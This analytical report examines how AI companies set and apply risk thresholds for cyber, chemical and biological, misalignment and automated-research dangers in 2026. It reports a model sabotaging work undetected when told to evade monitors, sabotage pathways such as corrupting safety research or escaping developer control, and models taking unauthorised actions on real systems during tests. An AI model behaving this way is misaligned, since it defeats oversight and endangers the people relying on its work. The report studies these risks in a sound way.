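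The second layer had also weakened in one respect, because OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it reveals in its written reasoning, and when testers told it to avoid detection, it could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the monitors. OpenAI thought Astra's good conduct elsewhere outweighed this. But some of the evidence for that conduct came from tests that Astra may have recognised as tests, so the case for release is noticeably weaker on this pathway than on the first.

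### What other companies would have needed to know

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum compared the cyber thresholds of six member companies as of January. It found two common themes: models that help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that can carry out entire attacks by themselves. Nearly all of OpenAI's evidence on Astra concerns the second. The experts deliberately avoided intervening in the model's work, so their experiments show little about how much a beginner could do with it.

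Other companies would have needed more information to classify the same model. Amazon's threshold is met if a model gives a "moderately skilled" person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations, material help beyond publicly available tools. Amazon would therefore have had to find out what such a person could already do. Meta had a threshold for finding and reliably exploiting critical unknown flaws in popular software "before defenders can find and patch them". A laboratory result that met this threshold when software makers took months to fix flaws might not meet it once they took days. Google's staff would have had to estimate both what attackers could already do and how quickly defenders fix flaws, along with other factors.

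The Forum also identified gaps that later showed up in the Astra case. Companies have little agreement on what counts as best-practice security, a problem similar to the difficulty over the term "hardened". Most frameworks barely cover highly skilled, well-funded attackers, who could do the most damage. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception, since it covers expert groups attacking hardened targets. Companies also haven't settled whether to worry more about one attacker causing a disaster or about thousands of beginners each causing a little more trouble until defenders can't keep up.

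### Ability, cost or speed

The thresholds differ because of a disagreement about what limits cyberattacks. If the main limit is the skill to find and exploit new flaws, OpenAI's threshold measures the right thing. The Zero Energy result fits this view. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

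Google DeepMind's researchers had emphasized cost in their 2025 study of 13 major attacks. A model can do a lot of harm by making familiar attacks cheaper, even if it discovers nothing new. The NCSC provided evidence for this in November, when it reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. It added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were combining existing hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

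That fits poorly with a threshold based on the discovery of new flaws. The rise began in the month of Astra's release, but the pattern doesn't appear to result from Astra's distinctive ability. Safeguards on one company's best model also have no effect on an open model that someone else has already published.

Others put the speed of defence first. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if an AI agent breaks something, but a hospital has a serious problem if its automated defence shuts down the wrong machine. Software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but a fix protects only the organisations that install it. In November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in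 incidents, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at enormous scale. Experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws discovered (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

The three arguments, which the NCSC made within about ten weeks, are consistent because different attacks have different bottlenecks. For an exploit that spreads by itself through well-protected systems, the hard part is finding a flaw nobody has fixed, so ability matters a great deal. For ordinary crime against badly maintained networks, cost matters more, because the flaws are already public. Defensive speed affects both, but in the first case the software maker has to write a fix quickly, and in the second the victim has to install one that may have existed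 for years.

OpenAI's Critical threshold is well suited to the first kind of attack, which is also the most likely to cause a sudden catastrophe, but it is a poor guide to the second, where harm would become severe by accumulating. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to change the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors more than their goals, which suggests that accumulated harm deserves more attention than the Critical threshold gives it. Some researchers try to weigh ability, cost and defence together in Bayesian models of cyber risk, which assign a probability to each step.

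### Did the threshold constrain OpenAI?

The threshold clearly affected OpenAI's decisions. The company paused non-compliant work as soon as it couldn't rule out the Critical level, delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and withheld the strongest cyber features from most users. But the Hugging Face incident had already led it to pause some training and tighten its security, so it's hard to tell how much of the delay the threshold alone caused.

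The timing suggests that OpenAI's framework constrained how it released Astra more than whether it did. OpenAI launched the model 27 days after its first public warning. It announced in a single post that Astra had met the threshold and that the safeguards were sufficient, then released it two days later. An internal safety group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership made the decision. The framework allows this, so OpenAI didn't break a promise.

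It is unclear whether the threshold could have stopped the release. AISI's early results and the loss of monitorability might have justified a longer delay, and OpenAI launched Astra with both unresolved. That may have been the right decision, given the restrictions on access and the low rates of misconduct in OpenAI's other tests. But the company published no minimum level of safeguard performance below which it would have withheld Astra, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was.

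## What do the published chemical and biological analyses show?

OpenAI could have Astra attack a real browser and see whether it succeeded. Nobody can responsibly run the equivalent experiment with a chemical or biological weapon, so developers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as written tests, expert ratings, planning exercises and trials in which people attempt safe laboratory work with and without a model. Anthropic concedes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that it couldn't check whether the biological designs the model produced would work.

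### Two routes, two kinds of attacker

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The threshold for known weapons concerns people with basic training, and the threshold for novel weapons concerns well-resourced teams that would otherwise need a world-leading specialist. Anthropic suggests there might be hundreds of such specialists worldwide.

Anthropic separates the routes because the attackers lack different things. A beginner lacks expertise that many trained scientists have, while a well-resourced team can hire trained scientists but may not find anyone able to do the original work. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic presumes such a team could already make a known weapon, so a model would make little difference to the team.

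He mostly rejects that distinction, because making a feasible project much easier still matters. This seems right, since a group that could succeed in principle may decide against a project that would take years, but could change its mind if a model shortened the work. The objection also weakens the case for leaving skilled teams that want known weapons outside both thresholds.

Trials that compare novices with and without a model suit the known-weapons route, but they provide almost no evidence about the novel-weapons route, where the attackers are already scientists. For that route, testers need to know whether competent generalists with a model can match the best specialists in a field. They also need to know whether the model can produce good original ideas, because a model that teaches very well might still be poor at inventing.

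In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the known-weapons risk "very low but not negligible" and the novel-weapons risk low, "with substantial uncertainty". The novel-weapons rating was higher even though Anthropic thought Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, couldn't yet help with such weapons. But their potential damage was far greater, and the only protection the company listed against them was continued monitoring of capabilities.

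### The precautionary decisions of 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. It had not established that the model crossed the known-weapons threshold, but it applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's own trials with novices had found notable uplift, which contributed to the decision. The paper also notes that earlier uplift studies were extremely small, some with eight to ten participants.

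The safeguards include classifiers, automated filters that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also vets users who need exemptions, pays outsiders to find ways past the filters, and protects the model's weights against theft. The filters did not cover everything at first, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. Anthropic kept the ordinary protections for Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model in this domain, rather than applying the stricter standard to every model it released.

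In June 2025, OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach its High level for biology, and described the safeguards it was building for them. The next month it treated a new product, ChatGPT agent, as High, although it said it lacked definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Like Google, both companies treated a model they couldn't clear as though it had crossed the threshold.

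### Trials with people

Whether the caution was warranted depends partly on what beginners can do with a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together modelled a dual-use biology project, one with both beneficial and harmful applications. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

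The participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no technical instruction, and they had to work out which supplies to use. The models ran without safety classifiers. The assessors didn't know which group had produced the results. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the study but had no authority over its design.

Four people in the AI group completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). So few people finished that this is only weak evidence that AI didn't help. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the actual completion rate, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

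The results were slightly different for partial progress, where participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers monitored. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is suggestive at best, because they chose this analysis after the fact and the range is consistent with no benefit.

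Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect when the work was done on paper or a computer. They gave 57 biology novices difficult questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to mid-2025 models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may overstate the novices' advantage. The study was also only partly randomised, because 47 participants were assigned to one condition at random but the other ten alternated between working with and without AI.

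The table compares these studies with three exercises that Anthropic ran on Mythos 5.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Models | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory work | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | Internet only | Mid-2025 | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues, written and computer tasks | 57 novices | Internet only | Mid-2025 | 4.16 times more accurate with AI |
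| Anthropic, chemical planning | Ten chemists with doctorates | Seven with the model, three with internet only | Early version of Mythos 5 | Moderate uplift |
| Anthropic, biological planning | Five teams of three | None reported | Early version of Mythos 5 | Moderate to high uplift on most steps, by the teams' own account, but critical gaps in every plan |
| Anthropic, defensive planning | Six biologists, each paired with an AI expert | Specialists and generalists, all with the model | Mythos 5 | Two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team |

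### Knowing and doing

The contrast between the two larger studies supports a long-standing criticism that written tests measure knowledge but not the ability to carry out a project, which building a weapon requires. A researcher who worked on the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), recalls that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It remained unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

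Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. Experts write the test questions and can recognize a good answer, whereas a beginner may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Some skills may also be easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. By the end, participants who had used AI found it less helpful than they had in the second week, and those without it had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

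Poor use of the models may also explain some of the gap. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. But in the laboratory trial, people who used AI more heavily did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this, so heavier use alone doesn't seem to close the gap.

Even the hands-on trial did not test a whole project, because participants worked on separate tasks in a laboratory that was already equipped. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that the participants could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project alone. The success rates are therefore limited evidence of what real attackers could do. The uplift in a real project could be larger or smaller than in the trial, because a model might help more or less with the parts that the trial left out.

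The usual reply to the criticism is that a developer has to decide before such evidence exists. The trial ended in August 2025 and the results came out in February 2026, by which time Anthropic had moved on to Claude Opus 4.6. A company that waited for a trial of each model would always be making decisions about a newer model that hadn't been through one. It can also remove a filter that turns out to be unnecessary, but it can't take back help already given to an attacker.

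This is a good argument for temporary safeguards but a weaker one for permanent ones. A developer can almost never rule out a capability completely, so the argument would justify restrictions whatever the evidence showed. Someone has to specify in advance what result would be reassuring enough to lift the restrictions.

An average multiplier may be the wrong result to look for. thezvi notes that Anthropic's August 2026 report cites the 1.4-fold estimate, and says uplift of that size doesn't worry him much. He worries mainly about a model that lets people do something they couldn't do at all before. A trial could easily miss such an effect if it occurred in only one participant in a hundred, and a hundred mostly undergraduate volunteers may not include anyone as determined as a terrorist.

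None of these results can set an upper limit on the uplift from models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues caution against using theirs as a worst-case estimate, because models, the tools built around them and people's skill at using them are all improving. However, the 2025 results are also the best available reason to doubt that uplift in laboratory work has risen as fast as test scores.

### Mythos 5 and the known-weapons threshold

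In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having crossed the known-weapons threshold, as it had with many earlier models, although the test results alone didn't require this conclusion. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a written virology test, well above the expert average of 0.221. It scored 0.91 and 0.77 on two long planning tasks, where Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. Two older models scored slightly higher on the second task, apparently because Mythos 5 gave shorter answers that omitted details the graders rewarded.

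Anthropic didn't take the drop as a sign of reduced danger. It says that, given the expert test results and the model's general strength, it would apply the label unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. It also says it is hard to be fully confident that a model passes this threshold. The classification is therefore more a decision about safeguards than a finding about what beginners can do.

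### The harder call on novel weapons

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the novel-weapons threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The strongest evidence against this conclusion came from the defensive exercise in the table, in which biologists planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

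The ranking comes from only six teams. If specialists and generalists were equally good, two generalist teams would take the top two places one time in five by chance (3/6 × 2/5). Every team also had the model, so the exercise didn't measure how far behind the generalists would have been without it. The ranking is better evidence that specialist knowledge gave little advantage on this one problem than that the model closed a large gap between generalists and specialists.

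Anthropic was also concerned because experts who tested Mythos 5 for weapons risks called it the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. Mythos 5 also kept performing well in an automated biology task when given potentially misleading data that had made earlier models perform worse. Anthropic took this as a sign of better judgement.

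The case against rested mainly on two weaknesses. Mythos 5 recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought were new. It also had poor strategic judgement, and would carry out a plan even after finding flaws in it. Anthropic added that, in its experience, AI tends to perform worse in real work than in well-defined tests, and that people need considerable scientific and AI expertise to get the best out of a model.

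These weaknesses would matter a great deal if the model had to run the whole project, but they matter less to a team of capable scientists, who can supply the strategy themselves. thezvi similarly argues that an attacker may be held up by one specific problem and could get past it with a single useful answer. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up expert groups working on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success.

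A model can do that and remain below the threshold because Anthropic's wording requires it to substitute for scarce experts. In February, the company had asked more broadly whether Opus 4.6 could provide uplift to actors who were already well resourced. For Mythos 5, the answer would apparently have been yes, since Anthropic says that without safeguards the model can "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

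thezvi considers substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about a threshold that ignores every other form of help. He also accuses Anthropic of having "moved some goalposts". The changes didn't all make the threshold harder to reach, however. In February, Anthropic described weapons whose damage would go far beyond that of Covid-19, while its July policy includes weapons with comparable consequences.

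### What the judgement changed

Anthropic largely acted as if the model had crossed the novel-weapons threshold. It gave Fable 5, the version for the general public, the wider protections set out in its policy for models above that threshold. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because sophisticated attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. In Anthropic's apps, an older model answered the blocked requests. Vetted researchers were to get fuller access through a separate programme.

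This made the classification less important in practice. The precaution also had a downside, because the people who lost access to the best model for biology were overwhelmingly doing legitimate work. Filters also can't prevent misuse of a stolen copy of the model. Anthropic acknowledged that a highly capable state actor making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing its weights, though it didn't think such actors were prioritising this.

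A finding that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold would therefore have been awkward for Anthropic mainly because of security. Anthropic has not promised to follow its own industry-wide security recommendation for such models, but it would have had to say publicly that it was not meeting that recommendation. The company instead rated the overall novel-weapons risk as low, but higher than for any previous model and with significant uncertainty.

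### The September reassessment

Anthropic reached the same two conclusions for its next major model, Claude Opus 5, and also for Claude Mythos 5.1, in a *System Card* (2026) published on 1 September. Mythos 5.1 was modestly more capable than Mythos 5, but Anthropic still found that it showed weak original thinking and poor judgement, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic held the judgement on novel weapons "with some uncertainty" and kept the same biology safeguards.

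This time, the specialists (two teams) did slightly better than the generalists (three teams) in the defensive exercise. The graders still couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The reversal from June is about what one would expect if the groups were close and the samples tiny, so it doesn't show that the newer model was less helpful.

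The expert ratings also varied. Anthropic asked reviewers to score the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The median score from biology experts was 2, meaning the model saved experts meaningful time. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4, which supports the company's conclusion. But with so few reviewers, the result depends heavily on which experts the company asks.

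Anthropic also repeated that it couldn't say with full confidence whether the model crossed the known-weapons threshold, sixteen months after first applying that threshold's safeguards. It has limited reason to settle the question, because its risk assessment process allows it to spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold once the protections for that threshold are in place.

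## How are routes traced when no human attacker is involved?

In the weapons and misuse analyses, somebody outside the company wants to cause harm. Analysts can assign that person a budget and a level of training, then work out what they still lack. There is nobody to profile when the danger is that a model will do something harmful of its own accord, as in OpenAI's second cyber pathway for Astra. Analysts then have to study the model's tendencies as well as its abilities, because a weaker model that occasionally tries to do damage may be more dangerous on this route than a very able one that never tries. They also have to consider what access the model has and how closely people check its work.

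The nearest human comparison is probably an untrustworthy employee, who can do more damage with more access. Anthropic's threshold for misalignment follows similar logic. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Reliance and access depend on how an organisation uses a model, so a company could cross the threshold without training a new one, by giving an existing model more access and reviewing less of its work.

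Internal use also matters because a misaligned model could damage its developer's research without being released. For misuse, Google must find the remaining risk acceptable only before external deployment. For misalignment and AI research, it must also do so before "high-risk" internal deployments, but not before further development. Anthropic's risk reports must cover internal models that pose significantly more of these risks than earlier ones. The August 2026 report includes a "Model 2" that the company has no plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

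### Harm at one remove

Anthropic first practised this kind of analysis on models that were in use in summer 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. In the full report, Anthropic (2025) based this judgement on Claude Opus 4's capabilities, its behavioural traits and the formal and informal safeguards around it.

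Anthropic's February 2026 risk report kept the same basic concern. It described an organisation that uses AI heavily, perhaps to write much of its critical code, and a model that exploits this access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model that spoils a safety experiment doesn't kill anyone directly, but people may die if the company believes the result and releases a more powerful model that it would otherwise have held back.

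Anthropic prioritizes actions that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, for example from 2% to 3%. Such an action would increase the expected harm by at least half, which is why Anthropic ranks this threat close to the catastrophes themselves.

The company then lists specific pathways. Its February list had eight, which fall into four groups: a model could weaken safety research, interfere with its successors, operate outside its developer's control, or distort the work of other AI developers and governments. Separating the pathways is useful because each requires different access and meets different obstacles. A company that guards its models well against theft, for instance, might still fail to notice poor safety research.

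| Report | Models in focus | Pathways | How Anthropic organises the argument | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Eight | Four claims about the model, then the safeguards | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 update | Claude Mythos Preview | Six | Whether the model would try, and whether it would succeed | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Eight | Eight claims, partly sorted by type of misalignment | Low |

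### Would it try, and would it succeed?

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, published on 7 April 2026, covers Claude Mythos Preview, a model then available to only a small set of customers. Because of this limited access, Anthropic left out the two pathways that run through other organisations. Harm through any of the remaining six would require the model to attempt a harmful action and succeed, and Anthropic assessed these two conditions separately.

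To judge whether the model would try, Anthropic drew on several kinds of evidence:

- the record of earlier models, which had shown no sign of consistently pursuing dangerous goals
- experiments in which researchers deliberately trained misaligned models
- checks on the tasks and data used in training
- tests of the finished model's behaviour, along with a trial period of internal use

Anthropic is fairly open about the weaknesses of each kind of evidence. It gave the record of earlier models less weight than before because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance on Opus 4.6. In the experiments, small changes to the company's normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment, but the researchers had used the much weaker Claude Sonnet 4. The checks on training tasks caught many faults but missed others, and Anthropic hadn't measured how well they worked. A separate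 check for tasks that might reward a model for seeking power found none that scored highly.

Some causes of misalignment are also easier to find than others. If training directly rewards bad behaviour, reviewers may see this in the data. They may see nothing if a model retains bad behaviour from an earlier stage of training, or learns it from many examples that each look harmless. Anthropic expects this harder-to-find misalignment to be patchy and unstrategic, and so less dangerous at current levels of ability, which is plausible but not yet well established.

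Anthropic looked at its monitoring and security to judge whether an attempt would succeed. Mythos Preview was already working as an autonomous agent across the company and could have performed most of the actions in question, so Anthropic could not just argue that the model lacked the opportunity.

The two halves of the argument are not fully independent, because both rely partly on tests of the model's ability to act covertly. Suppose analysts estimate a 1% chance of an attempt and a 5% chance that an attempt succeeds, for a combined risk of 0.05%. If the model is better at concealment than they think, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence and their monitoring is less likely to catch an attempt. The true figures might then be 10% and 50%, for a combined risk of 5%, a hundred times higher.

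Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned released model to date, but rated its overall risk higher than that of any earlier model. The risk was higher because the model was much more capable, people used it with less supervision, and it could still take concerning actions when something blocked it from finishing a task. Anthropic had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think they posed significant risks for this model, but said they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

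### From "very low" to "low"

The *Risk Report: August 2026* takes a more formal approach, sorting misalignment by whether Anthropic already has reason to think it exists and whether it would appear across many situations or only in particular ones. It then argues that each kind is unlikely, would do little harm, or would probably meet effective safeguards.

Most of this depends on the first claim on the list, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. As thezvi notes, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. For example, Anthropic gives four arguments against unknown, severe and widespread misalignment. It judges such misalignment "unlikely" on two of them, "somewhat unlikely" on the other two, and "very unlikely" on all four combined. That is fair if the arguments are largely independent. But the good record of earlier models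 and the good results of the alignment tests are both much less reassuring if models can hide what they are doing, so the combined case is weaker than it would be if the arguments were independent.

Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low", and Axios reports that it cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during tests that ran without the usual cyber safeguards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 31 August 2026) attributes the incidents to an operational security failure and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, so the incidents mainly changed how seriously it had to take them.

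The new rating mostly reflects lower confidence. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. He doubts that "very low" was ever a possible rating, because one of the eight claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, and the overall risk can't be lower than one of its parts. He is inclined to call the overall risk "medium".

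That disagreement is hard to settle because neither side strictly defines the words. Anthropic was right to lower its confidence after its models misbehaved outside a simulation. But outsiders can't tell how much worse things would have to get before the company moved to "medium", or what it would do differently if it did.

### The route that speeds up the others

AI systems that do AI research could cause harm whether or not they are misaligned, and in February Anthropic described several ways this might happen. Even if people stay in control, very fast progress could upset the balance of power within and between nations. If the systems have dangerous goals, they could use the new technology to pursue them. Progress in AI could also bring on every other threat sooner. Google also treats AI research ability as a risk factor for misuse, misalignment and broader social disruption.

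The common mechanism is that defenders lose time to prepare. Suppose a developer's tests give a year's warning that models will be able to help with a certain kind of attack, and defenders need a year to prepare. If AI progress doubles in speed, the warning shrinks to six months and the defenders are six months late, even though the attackers, the defenders and the accuracy of the tests haven't changed.

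Research automation could also undermine risk analysis. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment, and that analysts would then have to consider whether those systems had manipulated the evidence. The August report already includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, although Anthropic's staff remain responsible for the conclusions.

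The policy's threshold covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI. For now, Anthropic's evaluations focus on AI research, which suits its models' strengths and is easier to assess. The company has little evidence about other fields. In August it reported one interviewee's estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by about 10%. It also reported estimates that physical bottlenecks still limited AI's effect on biotechnology.

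### Two companies' tests

Anthropic and Google each have one threshold for replacing researchers and another for speeding up progress.

| Threshold | What has to happen | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: replacement | Models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and engineers | Human staff, at no more than about five times the cost |
| Anthropic: acceleration | AI capabilities improve twice as fast, plausibly in large part because of automation | Both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI |
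| Google: automation | A model could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities | Human teams, at roughly the same total cost |
| Google: acceleration | The use of a model has led to substantially faster AI progress | "Historical rates" |

Anthropic's acceleration test is the more precise of the two because it puts a number on the speed-up. In the company's example, the gain in a year is 81-fold instead of ninefold. The company stresses that doubling researchers' productivity is different from doubling progress. If a project takes 100 days, half of them spent waiting for computers to finish experiments, researchers who work twice as fast will still need 75 days, which makes the project only a third faster.

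By August, Anthropic was treating a doubling as a possible early warning. It worried most that AI would improve AI, with each gain feeding the next, and that "effective" scale (computing power and algorithmic efficiency combined) would grow by a factor of between 1,000 and 10 billion within a year. At the policy's illustrative rate of ninefold a year, that growth would take between about 3 and 10.5 years.

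Google puts no number on "substantially", which leaves it more room for judgement. Its acceleration level also describes something that has already happened, so Google might not be able to confirm that it had crossed the threshold until progress had sped up, though its alert thresholds are meant to give earlier notice. Anthropic counts a doubling that it observes or expects, which should allow it to act sooner if its forecasts are good.

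The replacement tests differ in scope. Anthropic's test requires a model that could substitute for the company's entire research staff. Google's test refers to "any team", which could mean every relevant team or just one. A model might match a small, specialised team years before it could match them all.

Google also recommends security level 3 on RAND's scale for acceleration and one level higher for full automation. The recommendation for acceleration is lower because Google expects the speed-up to come from models built into a company's own workflows, so someone who stole only the model would get less of the benefit.

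### Evidence from inside the company

Google counts its own rate of progress as evidence because it doubts that outsiders will work much harder than it does to speed up AI research. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic. Operational evidence is also closer to what the acceleration thresholds describe, since tests of isolated tasks can't show whether a whole laboratory is moving faster. In February, Anthropic was already looking for new methods as models neared the maximum scores on its existing tests.

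A newer test measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff once had to solve, excluding those that Mythos Preview could diagnose reliably. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%. Leaving out the problems it could diagnose reliably makes Mythos Preview look weaker than it is. Diagnosing known problems is also only part of a researcher's job, which includes deciding what is worth studying.

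Anthropic also has broader evidence from its daily work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its production software. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though it did not yet believe the speed had doubled. On the company's index of model capability, the Mythos models were several months ahead of the previous trend, but it did not think AI assistance had caused the jump.

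That last judgement shows how hard it is to attribute a speed-up to any one cause. Anthropic can't compare its progress with that of an identical company working without AI, and a company that is also hiring people and buying computers can't easily tell how much each has contributed. thezvi finds it hard to reconcile the fairly steady trend with the pace of change he sees. One possible explanation, which he considers a stretch, is that progress is getting harder at about the same time as AI is making researchers faster.

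METR has disputed Anthropic's reasoning twice. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. For its review of the August report, METR had access to extensive private data. That review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

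Those two findings are consistent, because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. But a threshold isn't working very well as a warning if well-informed reviewers can't rule out that it has already been crossed. Anthropic also has an interest in whether the threshold has been crossed, since crossing it would bring extra obligations, including outside review of any heavily redacted risk report.

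### What a list of pathways can miss

Anthropic can list only the pathways its staff have thought of. One of the eight claims in the August report is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the listed pathways cover enough of the risk. thezvi rejects this claim, though he considers the list useful and even necessary. He points out that Anthropic had these eight dangers in mind when it planned its defences, so good performance against those eight is weak evidence about a danger nobody planned for.

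Recent events support him. The incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating involved models breaking into outside systems while trying to complete a test, which doesn't fit neatly into any of the eight pathways. thezvi similarly thinks much of the harm in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was incidental to what the models were trying to do. He finds several of Anthropic's pathways "cartoonish" by comparison, because they require something closer to deliberate villainy.

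Anthropic has also narrowed the scope of its analysis. In February, its threat model included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. The April update excluded "honest mistakes", though it still covered harmful side effects of misaligned actions, and the August report excludes them as well. The narrower definition makes the analysis more manageable, but a model with enough access could corrupt a safety experiment as thoroughly by mistake as by scheming.

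Anthropic can reply that some of its evidence isn't tied to any particular pathway. If a model can't conceal its actions or carry out a long plan, it can't cause harm by any route that requires either ability, including routes nobody has listed. This is a strong reply to concerns about a patient, strategic model. It does little to address the risk of a model openly breaking rules to finish a task, which requires neither ability.

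A published list also gives critics something specific to challenge. If Anthropic had announced only that the risk was low, thezvi could have disagreed, but he couldn't have identified the step that failed or the kind of harm that was missing. He disputes much of the August argument but still came away with a moderately better opinion of Anthropic, partly because it disclosed problems it could have kept private.

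But criticism improves the analysis only if the company acts on it. Between February and August, Anthropic rebuilt the argument around its pathways and lowered its confidence in the conclusion, but kept essentially the same eight pathways.

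## Can the routes be given probabilities?

Ratings such as "low" and "very low" are hard to argue with, because nobody has said how likely "low" is. Some researchers outside the AI companies have tried to replace such words with numbers. They break a route to harm into factors that experts can estimate separately, then multiply them:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

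AI could raise any of these by bringing in people who couldn't have tried before, letting each person try more often, making an attempt more likely to work, or opening up more valuable targets.

### The arithmetic of a fire

The building in the earlier fire example had 0.1 kitchen fires a year, a 5% chance that the sprinkler fails and a 50% chance that the fire door is open. If a fire that gets past both protections does $4 million of damage, the expected damage is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 × $4,000,000, or $10,000 a year. This is an average over many years. In almost every year the damage is zero, and about once in 400 years it is $4 million.

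Now suppose a popular new fryer doubles the number of fires, and clutter in the corridors makes each fire 50% more likely to get past the protections and 20% more damaging when it does. Expected damage rises 3.6-fold (2 × 1.5 × 1.2), to $36,000, though someone who tested only the fryer would have found that it doubled.

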